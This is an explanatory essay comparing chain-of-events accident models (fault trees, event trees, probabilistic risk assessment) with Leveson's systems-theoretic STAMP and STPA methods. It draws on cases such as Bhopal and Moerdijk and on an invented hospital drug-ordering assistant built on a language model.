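# Systems-theoretic critiques of chain-of-events accident models, and STPA applied to AI

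## Accident models, fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers try to anticipate how a system could hurt people, and most of their methods model an accident as a sequence of failures and errors, each causing the next, that ends in injury or the loss of something valuable. Since the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues have argued that this model doesn't account for many modern accidents. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes losses to inadequate control of a system's behaviour. The argument first concerned aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, and researchers have since extended it to artificial intelligence.

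Both sides are arguing about accident models, which are general accounts of how accidents happen. Nobody can look for causes without one. Thomas (2015), in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, describes hazard analysis as investigating a loss before it happens. The analyst needs a model of the system and a model of how accidents happen, even if these exist only in the analyst's mind.

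The choice of accident model affects which causes an analyst finds and which fixes they recommend. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and the operators could not correct the problem before the core began to melt. An analyst who thinks of accidents as component failures will find the valve and recommend a better valve, a second valve or more frequent testing. But investigators also found that the "open valve" light on the control panel showed only whether power was reaching the valve, not whether the valve was open. The light worked as designed, so an analyst looking only for broken parts would miss it. Thomas is not neutral here, since he developed a rival method with Leveson. A careful analyst using the older methods might well have listed "operators misjudge the valve position" among the possible errors,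 but would have had to think of looking for it.

The older chain-of-events model explains a loss as the result of a sequence of failures or errors, which may branch. It takes little training to use. In one of Thomas's teaching examples, the stone of the Washington Monument was crumbling because cleaners used harsh chemicals to remove pigeon droppings. The pigeons came to eat spiders, the spiders came to eat gnats, and the gnats were attracted by the lights at dusk. The solution was to turn the lights on later. An investigator who stopped at the first cause would have changed the detergent instead, and the chain itself provides no basis for deciding where to stop.

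### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the combinations of events that would cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out the standard procedure for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst first names the unwanted event, called the top event. Examples in the handbook range from an airliner crash that kills several hundred people to a car that does not start. If the top event is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analyst sees too little of the system. A good choice can save a great deal of work. For the whole Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts drew only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a "fault launch".

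The analyst must also decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. In Vesely and colleagues' example of a desk telephone, an analyst investigating a quiet bell can draw the boundary close around the telephone, but one investigating static on the line has to extend it towards the poles and the exchange. Causes outside the boundary will not appear in the tree.

The analyst starts with the top event, identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and joins each level to the one above with a gate. Under an OR gate, the upper event happens if at least one of the lower events happens. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of a hardware fault, a human error, or a test that left it closed. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower events do. For example, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the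 battery fail.

An example will help, and it will return in later sections. It is invented, and so are all its numbers. A hospital uses an assistant built on a language model to draft drug orders. A doctor approves each draft, and a pharmacist then checks the order before the drug goes to the patient. The top event is that a wrong dose reaches the patient. In words, the tree looks like this:

- A wrong dose reaches the patient, if **all** of these happen (AND):
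  - The draft contains a wrong dose, if **at least one** of these happens (OR):
    - the draft relies on an out-of-date body weight
    - the draft gives milligrams in place of micrograms
  - The doctor approves the wrong dose
  - The pharmacist passes the wrong dose

Analysts then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of bottom-level events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: an old weight with two missed checks, and a unit slip with two missed checks. No single event in this tree can cause the top event alone. When a tree does have such an event, it is often a weak link, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) treats it as an obvious target for improvement.

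Fault trees can include events other than component failures, although Thomas lists a restriction to component failures among the general limits of the traditional methods. That restriction may still describe how people often use fault trees. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault. If one leaf of a drawbridge flips up because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, since it opened on command, but the event is a fault and belongs in the tree, as does the attendant. A doctor's approval of a wrong draft can be included in the same way. Matters of degree are harder to include. Each event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or does not, and Stamatelatos and colleagues concede that even a valve that opens partway is awkward to model. A dose that is four per cent too high raises the same difficulty.

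### Event trees and bow ties

In an event tree, the analyst instead starts with an initiating event and works forward through the safeguards, splitting the path at each one according to whether it succeeds or fails. The method suits systems with several layers of protection, according to *Event trees*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter. Nuclear analysts adapted it from the decision trees used in business schools and renamed it because automatic safety systems leave few decisions to make, as they explain in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975). Their example starts with a broken cooling pipe. The path then splits on whether the reactor shuts down, whether emergency cooling reaches the core, whether the plant removes radioactive material from the air inside the containment building, and whether it removes the heat. These four splits give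 up to sixteen paths, with consequences from slight to very serious, though analysts can omit a split where an earlier failure has already determined the result.

In the hospital, the initiating event is a draft with a wrong dose. Suppose that this happens in 0.02 of orders, that the doctor misses the error in 0.1 of those, and that the pharmacist misses it in 0.05 of the ones that get past the doctor. Every order then follows one of these paths:

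| Path | Share of all orders | In 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is right | 0.98 | 9,800 |
| Wrong draft, doctor catches it | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 180 |
| Wrong draft, doctor misses it, pharmacist catches it | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0019 | 19 |
| Wrong draft, both miss it | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001 | 1 |

The bottom row is the top event of the fault tree. The row above it, which the fault tree does not show, counts nineteen orders in which only the pharmacist kept the error from reaching the patient. The event tree, however, leaves out old weights and confused units. It shows the order of events but not how each one came about, while a fault tree shows how events came about but not their order.

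A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree. The unwanted event is the knot in the middle, with its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. On the connecting lines, the analyst marks the barriers that should stop each cause and the measures that could limit the consequences. For the drug order, the old weight and the unit slip are on the left, and the doctor and the pharmacist are the barriers. On the right, a nurse might notice the symptoms or the ward might give an antidote, and the outcomes range from no lasting harm to death. Many bow ties contain no numbers. People draw them to show staff and managers what each barrier is supposed to stop.

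### How the numbers combine

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are, usually by putting numbers on fault trees and event trees. Its practitioners ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, traces these three questions to a 1981 article by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick.

For an OR gate the analyst adds:

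P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction removes the cases counted twice. Suppose the old weight spoils 0.015 of drafts and the unit slip spoils 0.005, which add up to 0.02. If the two causes are independent, both occur in 0.000075 of drafts, so the exact figure is 0.019925. Analysts usually ignore the difference and use the plain sum, which is called the "rare event approximation". Vesely and colleagues put its error at about ten per cent or less when each probability is below 0.1. The approximation is conservative because the sum is slightly too high.

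For an AND gate the analyst multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If A is the wrong draft, B the doctor's miss and C the pharmacist's miss, the probability that an order leads to a wrong dose is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A hospital handling 2,000 orders a day would give a patient a wrong dose about once every five days.

The same total can be broken down by cut set. If both checks catch the two kinds of error equally well, the old weight contributes 0.015 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.000075 and the unit slip 0.000025. Old weights therefore account for three quarters of the risk, so the hospital knows to fix them first. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this kind of ranking as valuable as the total. In their experience, often only 10 to 20 per cent of the bottom-level events in a tree contribute significantly to the top event, and the rest need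 less money and attention.

In a large assessment, event trees supply the accident sequences and fault trees supply probabilities for the events in them. The analyst uses records where they exist, such as those showing how often a pump fails to start. When there are no data for an event, such as the failure of a whole cooling system, the analyst draws a fault tree down to parts that do have data. An assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees combined in this way.

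### What the result takes for granted

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on several assumptions, and most of the later argument is about whether they hold.

The hospital must be able to define its top event. Vesely and colleagues think that failure is usually easier to define than success. People can argue for years about whether an aircraft is good, but they rarely argue about whether it has crashed. A "wrong dose" is harder to define than a crash but easier to define than a good aircraft. The hospital can adopt a rule, for instance that any dose outside a published range is wrong, but the calculated probability is then only the probability that a dose falls outside that range.

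The analyst must also know which branches to include. Vesely and colleagues write that a fault tree covers "only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". The drug-order tree has no branch for the right dose sent to the wrong patient, or for an order that the assistant should have drafted but did not. Thomas describes an explosion at a tank with a main relief valve and a backup. Analysts had done an extensive quantitative study and were reassured by the low probability that both valves would fail together. They had not examined the wiring of the indicator light, which, as at Three Mile Island, showed only that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had opened. They could not assign a probability to a design error, so their calculation did not include it.

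The rates also have to be stable. Vesely and colleagues define an outcome's probability as the limit approached by the fraction of trials that produce it when the same experiment is repeated many times. The experiment is no longer the same if the language model is updated or the doctor grows used to good drafts.

Finally, either the checks must be independent of one another or the analyst must have the correct conditional rates. The 0.05 in the example is the pharmacist's miss rate for wrong orders *that a doctor has already approved*. A rate measured on unsigned test orders may be too low, because a doctor's signature reassures the pharmacist. And if the doctor and the pharmacist both read the patient's weight from the same out-of-date record, the dose will look right to each of them. Engineers call this a common cause failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example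 of two valves of similar design on redundant lines, with the same workload and environment, which are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. Thomas objects that analysts often multiply separate rates as though independence were certain. That is a fair complaint about practice, but the general formula does not require independence, only conditional rates, which someone has to measure or guess.

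### Origins, and three disputes

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree for the Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns and dates their work to about 1961, while Boeing's guide to the technique gives 1962. Boeing applied it to the entire missile from 1964, and *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) also places its early use in the development of the 747 airliner. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the probability of bringing the astronauts home, found it unacceptably low, and largely gave up such calculations until it lost the Challenger shuttle in 1986. In the nuclear industry, a statistician at General Electric proposed in 1953 to estimate the chance of a disaster by examining each link in a "chain of events". Bartel reports that after eight months the company concluded that it could not obtain realistic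 figures, partly because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure. The government tried again in 1972 with Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the official who discussed the plan with him was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet. The study, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975 as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and was criticised so harshly that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disavowed its executive summary. Its reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident, because reviewers decided that the study offered insights into the accident that they could not easily have got by other means. According to NASA, every commercial nuclear plant in the United States now uses PRA.

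The doubts never quite went away, and three of them matter most for AI.

1. **Which methods find more of the ways in which a system can do harm?** Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that people who examine a model, a dataset or a user's behaviour in isolation will miss hazards that arise between them, and they turn to Leveson's approach instead. It is a separate matter whether that approach finds more than a good team with a fault tree would.
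2. **Should the findings carry probabilities?** Rae and colleagues believe that numerical risk assessment, done well, probably helps people to design safer systems, but they find too little evidence that the total at the top of the tree is accurate. Yet a hospital with forty possible hazards and no numbers still has to decide which to tackle first.
3. **What if there is no event to analyse?** Suppose that, over ten years, doctors lose the habit of working out doses themselves and hospitals come to depend on one supplier's assistant. Patients may be worse off, though no order was wrong on any particular day and nobody broke a rule. What would an analyst write at the top of the tree?

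## The systems-theoretic case against chains of events

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her during her first week on a computer science faculty to ask about "software safety" on a torpedo project. She told him she knew nothing about it, then spent thirty years on the problem. Around 2000 she grew discouraged because engineers were working hard on safety analyses that did not seem to prevent many accidents. She concluded that the accident model behind these analyses was at fault.

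*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) summarises the argument. An analyst who describes an accident as a chain of events has to choose where the chain starts and what connects its links, with little help from the method. In some accidents, no component fails, and software usually contributes to accidents by doing what its designers specified. A one-way chain does not show how people and organisations react to the results of their own actions. Safety margins can also shrink for years before anything happens that an investigator would list as an event. If this is all true, engineers need an accident model that starts from something other than events.

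### Choosing the start and the links

In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Two of the events that led to the crash are undisputed. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and later he typed "R" into the flight management system, a computer that helped the crew navigate. The approach chart gave R as the identifier for Rozo, but the pilot should have typed all four letters of "ROZO". In the computer, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

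Leveson lists seven explanations of why a request for Rozo led to a course for Romeo. The right-hand column below adds who could have acted on each one.

| What connected the two events | Who could have acted |
|---|---|
| The pilot was in a hurry and did not check where the new course led | The pilot |
| The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot | The crew |
| The chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo | The makers of the chart and the computer's database |
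| The computer did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that identifier | The computer's designers |
| The airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers or trained them well enough on the computer's logic | The airline |
| The company that supplied both charts and databases had not told airlines how they differed | The supplier |
| No single worldwide standard covered the suppliers of navigation databases | International standards bodies |

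Leveson considers all seven explanations plausible and thinks each would explain the sequence by itself. An investigator's choice of only one may therefore reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. Leveson wants the analysis to include all seven.

The seven answers are compatible, though. If the chart and the computer had used the same identifier, the missing cross-check would have done no harm. An analyst could put all seven into a branching fault tree. Leveson's complaint still holds in a narrower form, because nothing in the method prompts an analyst who has found one answer to look for the other six.

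Investigators also choose where the chain starts. They work backwards from the loss and stop for practical reasons. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, or one they know how to correct, or they may have run out of information. Sometimes the next step back would embarrass their employer. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who worked on nuclear plant safety, suggested that investigators often stop at the operator because it is hard to trace causes back through a human being.

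Where the search for causes stops can matter a great deal. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way and damaged the control cables. The pilot landed safely because he had taught himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines. Federal investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and decided that it only had to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

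Leveson uses this case to show the harm that a "root cause" can do, but it is less clear that the accident model caused that harm. The investigators who wanted a new design were looking at the same events as the manufacturer, which had an obvious reason to blame the baggage handler instead. A company that wants to protect itself can probably misuse any accident model, although a chain of events makes it easy to stop the analysis at a person who is convenient to blame.

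### Accidents in which nothing fails

In engineering, a component fails when it does not meet its specification. Its reliability is the probability that it will meet the specification over a given time under given conditions. Leveson argues that safety engineers often confuse reliability with safety, and that neither guarantees the other. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An old railway signal can break and still be safe if a weight pulls its arm to "stop" when the cable snaps.

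Her main example of an accident without a failure is one at a chemical reactor in England, which the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982.

1. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor. It also controlled the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction.
2. The programmers had instructions for any fault in the plant: the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were.
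3. One day, the computer had added the catalyst and had just begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water continued to flow at a low rate.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents of the reactor escaped into the atmosphere.

Every component, including the software, met its specification. A second computer with the same instructions, or a more reliable valve, would still have held the water at a low rate. The instruction to freeze the controls may have looked cautious when someone wrote it, and at most moments it would have been, but it was dangerous in the short interval between adding the catalyst and increasing the water flow.

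The loss of the Mars Polar Lander followed the same pattern. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. The software treated these signals as indicating that the spacecraft had landed, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still descending.

A fault tree can include the reactor accident, since "cooling water stays low after catalyst enters" is the same kind of fault as the drawbridge opening at the wrong moment. But the analyst has to think of that fault first, and will not find it by asking how each part of the plant might break, because no part breaks in this accident.

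The sociologist Charles Perrow had already named this kind of accident a "system accident" in 1984, as Leveson (2004) acknowledges in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems whose parts interact in ways that designers and operators cannot fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one spreads quickly to the others. Perrow thought that serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen, which is why he called them normal, and that society should give up some technologies altogether. Leveson accepts much of his analysis but is more hopeful about prevention. She thinks that engineers can find dangerous interactions and design them out, provided that they look for interactions as well as failures.

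### Software and its requirements

Leveson expects more of these accidents largely because of software. In her account, a program is the design of a machine without the physical machine. An expert on autopilots specifies how an autopilot should behave, and a software engineer, who usually lacks that expertise, turns the specification into instructions for a general-purpose computer. The instructions do not rust or crack. When they contribute to an accident, the computer is usually executing them as the programmer intended, and the mistake lies in the requirements, the statement of what the program should do. At Kletz's reactor, nobody had told the programmers that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order did not matter.

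Leveson wrote in 2011 that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. As evidence, she cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. This fits Leveson's view, but the study covers only errors caught in testing on two spacecraft, so it cannot show that flawed requirements cause nearly all serious software-related accidents.

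If Leveson is right, some standard remedies will not help much. Testing a program against its requirements cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong. She argues that a fault tree box labelled "software fails" is useless and misleading because it does not specify which behaviour would be dangerous. Backup systems can also add problems. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions.

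The hospital assistant from the earlier example only partly fits this account. When it calculates a dose from an out-of-date weight, it may be doing exactly what the hospital asked, using the weight in the patient's record. The requirement should have included a limit on how old that weight could be. The confusion of milligrams and micrograms is harder to classify. Nobody specified it, but nothing broke either, and the developers never wrote out rules for how the language model picks a unit.

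### Feedback

A link in a chain of events means that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. Leveson objects that this makes it "difficult or impossible" to include feedback, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. She compares an operator's work to steering a boat. The helmsman sees another ship and turns left. Wind and current push the boat off course, so he keeps correcting. Then the other ship turns too, and his first decision, which was sensible when he made it, is now wrong. It would be hard to identify one moment as the error.

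Feedback can also spoil a calculation, such as the figure of 1 wrong dose in 10,000 orders for the hospital. Suppose that a better assistant halves the rate of wrong drafts to 0.01. The doctors now see so few errors that they begin to skim, and their miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the pharmacists' rate stays the same, the new result is

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.00015

or 1.5 orders in 10,000. The assistant has improved, and patients receive half as many wrong doses again as before. An event tree can hold the old rates or the new ones, but nothing in it shows that the doctor's rate depends on the assistant's. An analyst who knows about the dependence can update the figures, and defenders of event-based methods reply that they never took causation to be linear in the first place.

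### Drift

Feedback can also work slowly, through budgets and habits. Leveson's chief example is the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. In a chain-of-events account, a worker washed out some pipes, and nobody inserted the metal disc that should have backed up the valves. Water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that gives off great heat when it reacts with water. The tank's contents reacted, the relief valve opened, and the wind carried the gas over the people who lived nearby. By conservative estimates, 2,000 people died and 200,000 were injured. The company and the Indian government blamed the worker who had washed the pipes, although the company's lawyers argued that someone had let the water in deliberately.

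Leveson thinks it hardly matters how the water got in, because the plant had several defences against what followed, and none was in working order.

- The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at or below 5°C. Managers had switched the unit off to save money and usually stored the chemical at nearly 20°C. They also raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C.
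- The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, was out of service, and the gas came out at nearly two and a half times the pressure it could handle.
- The flare tower, which should have burned the gas off, was not working either and was too small for a leak of that size.
- The water curtain reached 40 to 50 feet, and the gas left the stack at 108 feet.
- The warning siren went off twenty to thirty times a week for other purposes, so people could not tell a real alert from a routine one.

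Demand for the chemical had dropped after 1981, and the plant was running at less than half its capacity. Union Carbide pressed the local managers to reduce losses, so they halved the maintenance and operating staff and eliminated the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe washing. Two years before the disaster, a company safety team had reported leaking valves and filter cleaning without the discs, but nobody made sure the plant fixed these problems. Nobody decided to run a dangerous plant, and top management said the cuts reduced waste and would not affect safety.

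Structural drift is the gradual movement of an organisation towards danger through decisions that each seem reasonable. Leveson takes the idea from Rasmussen, who argued that people under pressure to produce more at lower cost keep looking for savings within their own jobs, and that together they push the organisation towards the limit of safe operation without seeing how close it is. Eventually, an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident. If a safety measure had prevented that variation, Rasmussen wrote, the accident "would very likely be released by another cause at another point in time". He also thought the drift was predictable, because people change their habits in search of efficiency rather than at random. If he was right, managers could watch for the drift.

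Drift undermines calculations that treat safeguards as independent. Suppose a plant has five safeguards, each out of order one day in ten. If they fail independently, all five will be out together on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. But if one round of budget cuts disables all five, they will all stay out until someone restores the budget. A fault tree can include a common cause failure of this kind, but only if the analyst treats the budget as part of the system, which few analysts do.

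Nobody can test the claim that another trigger would have caused the Bhopal disaster. Leveson supports it with a similar leak at the plant a year earlier, but that leak did not become a catastrophe, so the details of the event must have made some difference. She also starts from a plant where the disaster did happen. Finding out how often cost-cutting leads to disaster would require counting the plants that made similar cuts and had none. The Bhopal plant would probably have remained very dangerous even with a new disc in the pipe, but the claim that an accident was inevitable is a guess.

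### Safety as a control problem

STAMP, Leveson's replacement for chain-of-events models, starts from the safety constraint, a condition that the system must maintain to stay safe. At Bhopal, one such constraint was that water must not touch the methyl isocyanate. At Kletz's reactor, cooling water had to be flowing whenever catalyst entered. Losses happen when the system violates a constraint because nothing enforced it adequately. In STAMP, the causes still include component failures, such as a broken valve, along with bad designs, unsafe interactions and poor management.

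Controllers enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, a program, a manager or a regulator. Drawing on control theory, Leveson says every controller needs four things: a goal, a way of affecting the process, a way of observing its state, and a model of it. A thermostat's goal is a set temperature. It affects the process by switching the heater on and off, observes the temperature through a sensor, and has a model made up of the latest reading and a rule for responding to it.

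The stored reading is a simple process model, meaning a controller's representation of the state of the thing it controls. A process model can be a person's belief or values in a program's memory, and feedback keeps it up to date. If someone puts the thermostat's sensor in a sunny window, the stored temperature will be too high and the heater will stay off in a cold room, although every part works. Leveson explains many accidents by this kind of mismatch between the process model and the actual state. In 1987 the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open. He assumed they were closed, because he could not see them from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The ferry capsized, and 193 people died.

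The control loops form a hierarchy called the control structure. Legislators constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operators, and operators constrain machines. Commands go down, and reports, test results and complaints come back up. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, because a manufacturer has to tell its customers how it assumed they would use the product, and has to hear from them if they use it differently. At each level, an analyst can ask whether anyone was responsible for the constraint, whether their instructions were adequate and reached the level below, whether the people there carried them out, and whether anyone would have found out if they had not. An investigator can use these questions to continue past the operator's mistake.

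"Control" in this sense need not involve a person giving orders. At the reactor, a mechanical interlock could have kept the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed. The designers instead relied on software to open the valves in the right sequence, so someone had to write that requirement down.

In the hospital, one constraint might be that no patient receives a dose outside the safe range for their current weight. The doctor, the pharmacist and the assistant each have a process model that includes the weight, and the patient's record is the feedback that should keep all three models up to date. Leveson argued in 2004 that software that advises a human controller is critical to safety, because it controls the process indirectly and its errors can lead to accidents. This reasoning applies to the assistant even if it only drafts orders.

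STAMP still depends on the analyst's judgement, although Leveson hopes for a "less subjective" understanding of accidents. The analyst has to decide which controllers to include and how far up the hierarchy to go. After an accident, it is also easy to name the constraint that somebody should have enforced. The questions at each level make analysts less likely to overlook the managers and the regulator, but two analysts can still draw different control structures for the same hospital.

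### The explosion at Moerdijk

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), illustrates the model with a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. She takes the facts from the Dutch Safety Board's report. The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor, and the operators were warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and produced gas, and the pressure rose.

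Liquid in a nearby vessel then passed its maximum level. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep the liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating and more gas formed. The pressure soon rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The blast and the burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

The protective devices all worked as designed. The only physical parts that failed were the reactor and the vessel, after the pressure had reached a critical level. The automatic system kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but nobody had designed it to account for the other effects of the outlet closing.

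Most of what the operators did is understandable given their process model, though it looks careless at first. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms and did not use the manual trip switches. They had not been trained to start up the plant, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, because their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The reactor had too few sensors to detect the hotspots that were forming. The computer that ran the plant was little help because its designers had configured it for normal operation.

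Operators and designers also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Part of the drift at Moerdijk was therefore a chemical change that no one's process model reflected. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, without an explosion. Higher up, managers let the operators write the start-up instructions and never had safety engineers review them. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

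This is a good case for looking beyond failures, but a weaker one for the claim that doing so requires STAMP. Leveson describes the Dutch report as written from a failure point of view, but praises it for going well beyond a list of failures. The investigators had already found most of what she uses. Her analysis adds questions that the report left open, such as why the designers did not include an emergency stop and whether the plant's hazard analysts could have known about the incidents elsewhere. The investigators could have asked the people involved these questions if they had thought of them in time.

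### Incomplete or misleading?

Leveson makes two claims about event chains, and they need different evidence. The weaker claim is that chains are incomplete. Leveson grants that they work best when one or several physical components fail, but says they can miss other kinds of accidents. The reactor in England and the explosion at Moerdijk are enough to show that an analyst who looks only for failures can miss accidents.

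The strong claim is that event chains mislead, because an analyst who has one will stop looking and fix the wrong thing. Leveson makes this claim when she writes that naming a root cause for Bhopal is "misleading at best", and that event-chain models "cannot describe this process adequately". To support it, she would have to show that people who use chains make worse decisions than they would have made with another model. The DC-10 case comes closest to showing this. The Challenger investigation is evidence against the claim, since Leveson reports that the investigators used an event chain to find the physical cause and then recommended changes to the organisation. She answers that such reports depend on who investigates, whereas the accident model should guide any competent team to the same factors.

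In her 2026 paper, Leveson leans towards the modest claim. She writes that the new approach "does not throw out the old assumptions" about the causes of losses but extends them, and that a new model has to include the traditional chain of failures. She had already written of extending the traditional models in the preface to her 2011 book. But in the 2026 paper she also calls for a "paradigm change", and she defines risk by the power of the controls to enforce the constraints rather than by the probability and severity of failures, as the older definition did. An engineer can add unsafe interactions to a fault tree and keep the rest of the method. Giving up probability as the measure of risk is a much larger change, and nothing that happened at Cali, Bhopal or Moerdijk requires it.

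STAMP is a theory of why losses happen and does not include a procedure for analysis. Investigators apply it after an accident using a method called CAST, as Leveson did for Moerdijk, and engineers apply it using STPA, a method for finding losses that have not happened yet.

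## How STPA works

STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) has four steps. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, models the control structure, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out why they might happen. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the procedure mainly through the wheel brakes of an airliner. Engineers can start STPA before they have a detailed design, or apply it to a system already in use. The hospital's drug-order assistant can illustrate each step, though the details are again invented and a real analysis would be much longer.

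### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a leak of sensitive information. The stakeholders choose the losses, and they should name only outcomes, not causes such as "human error". Suppose that the hospital's managers, staff and patients agree on two:

- L-1: A patient dies or is injured.
- L-2: Confidential information about a patient reaches someone who has no right to it.

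A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. The system is everything its designers have some control over, and the environment is everything else. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so a release of radioactive material is a hazard even when the wind would carry it away from the nearest town. Likewise, the staff in the hospital cannot control how well a patient tolerates an overdose, so every overdose is a hazard, including the many that would do no harm.

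The analyst then inverts each hazard to get the safety constraint that would prevent it.

| Hazard | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: A patient receives a drug meant for someone else, or a dose outside the published range for their current weight and condition | L-1 | Patients must receive only drugs meant for them, in doses within that range |
| H-2: A patient does not receive a drug by the time they need it | L-1 | Patients must receive each drug by the time they need it |
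| H-3: People with no right to see a patient's information have access to it | L-2 | Only people with a right to see a patient's information may have access to it |

Some constraints apply after a hazard has occurred. For example, if a patient receives a dose outside the range, the staff must find out and limit the harm. The constraint does not specify how, because if the analyst wrote "install an alarm" at this stage, the engineers might never consider a better solution.

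The hazards define what "unsafe" means for the rest of the analysis, so Leveson and Thomas advise against using that word in a hazard. An analyst could not tell from "A patient receives an unsafe dose" which doses are unsafe, so H-1 refers to a published range. The drawback is that a dose within the range does not count as a hazard here, even if it harms an unusual patient.

### The control structure

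The analyst next models the control structure. The bottom level is the process that everyone is trying to control, in this case the patient's drug treatment.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives | What its process model should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Sets rules and staffing, gives the vendor access to data | Incident reports, the vendor's test results | How well the checks on orders work |
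| Vendor | Updates the model, changes its standing instructions | Error reports, test scores | How the hospital's staff use the drafts |
| Doctor | Asks for a draft, approves, corrects or rejects it, stops an order | The draft, the patient record, the patient | The patient's condition, and when the assistant is reliable |
| Assistant | Submits a draft | The doctor's request, the patient record | The patient's weight, condition and other drugs |
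| Pharmacist | Releases an order or sends it back | The approved order, the patient record | The patient's weight, condition and other drugs |

The patient record, in which the ward staff enter weights and test results, appears only as feedback, because it makes no decisions.

Some of these choices are debatable. The assistant has no authority over the doctor, so an analyst could treat a draft as information for the doctor instead of a control action. Leveson and Thomas think such choices rarely affect the results much. If the analyst classifies a draft as feedback, they will still ask what happens when it is missing or wrong, but in the fourth step instead of the third.

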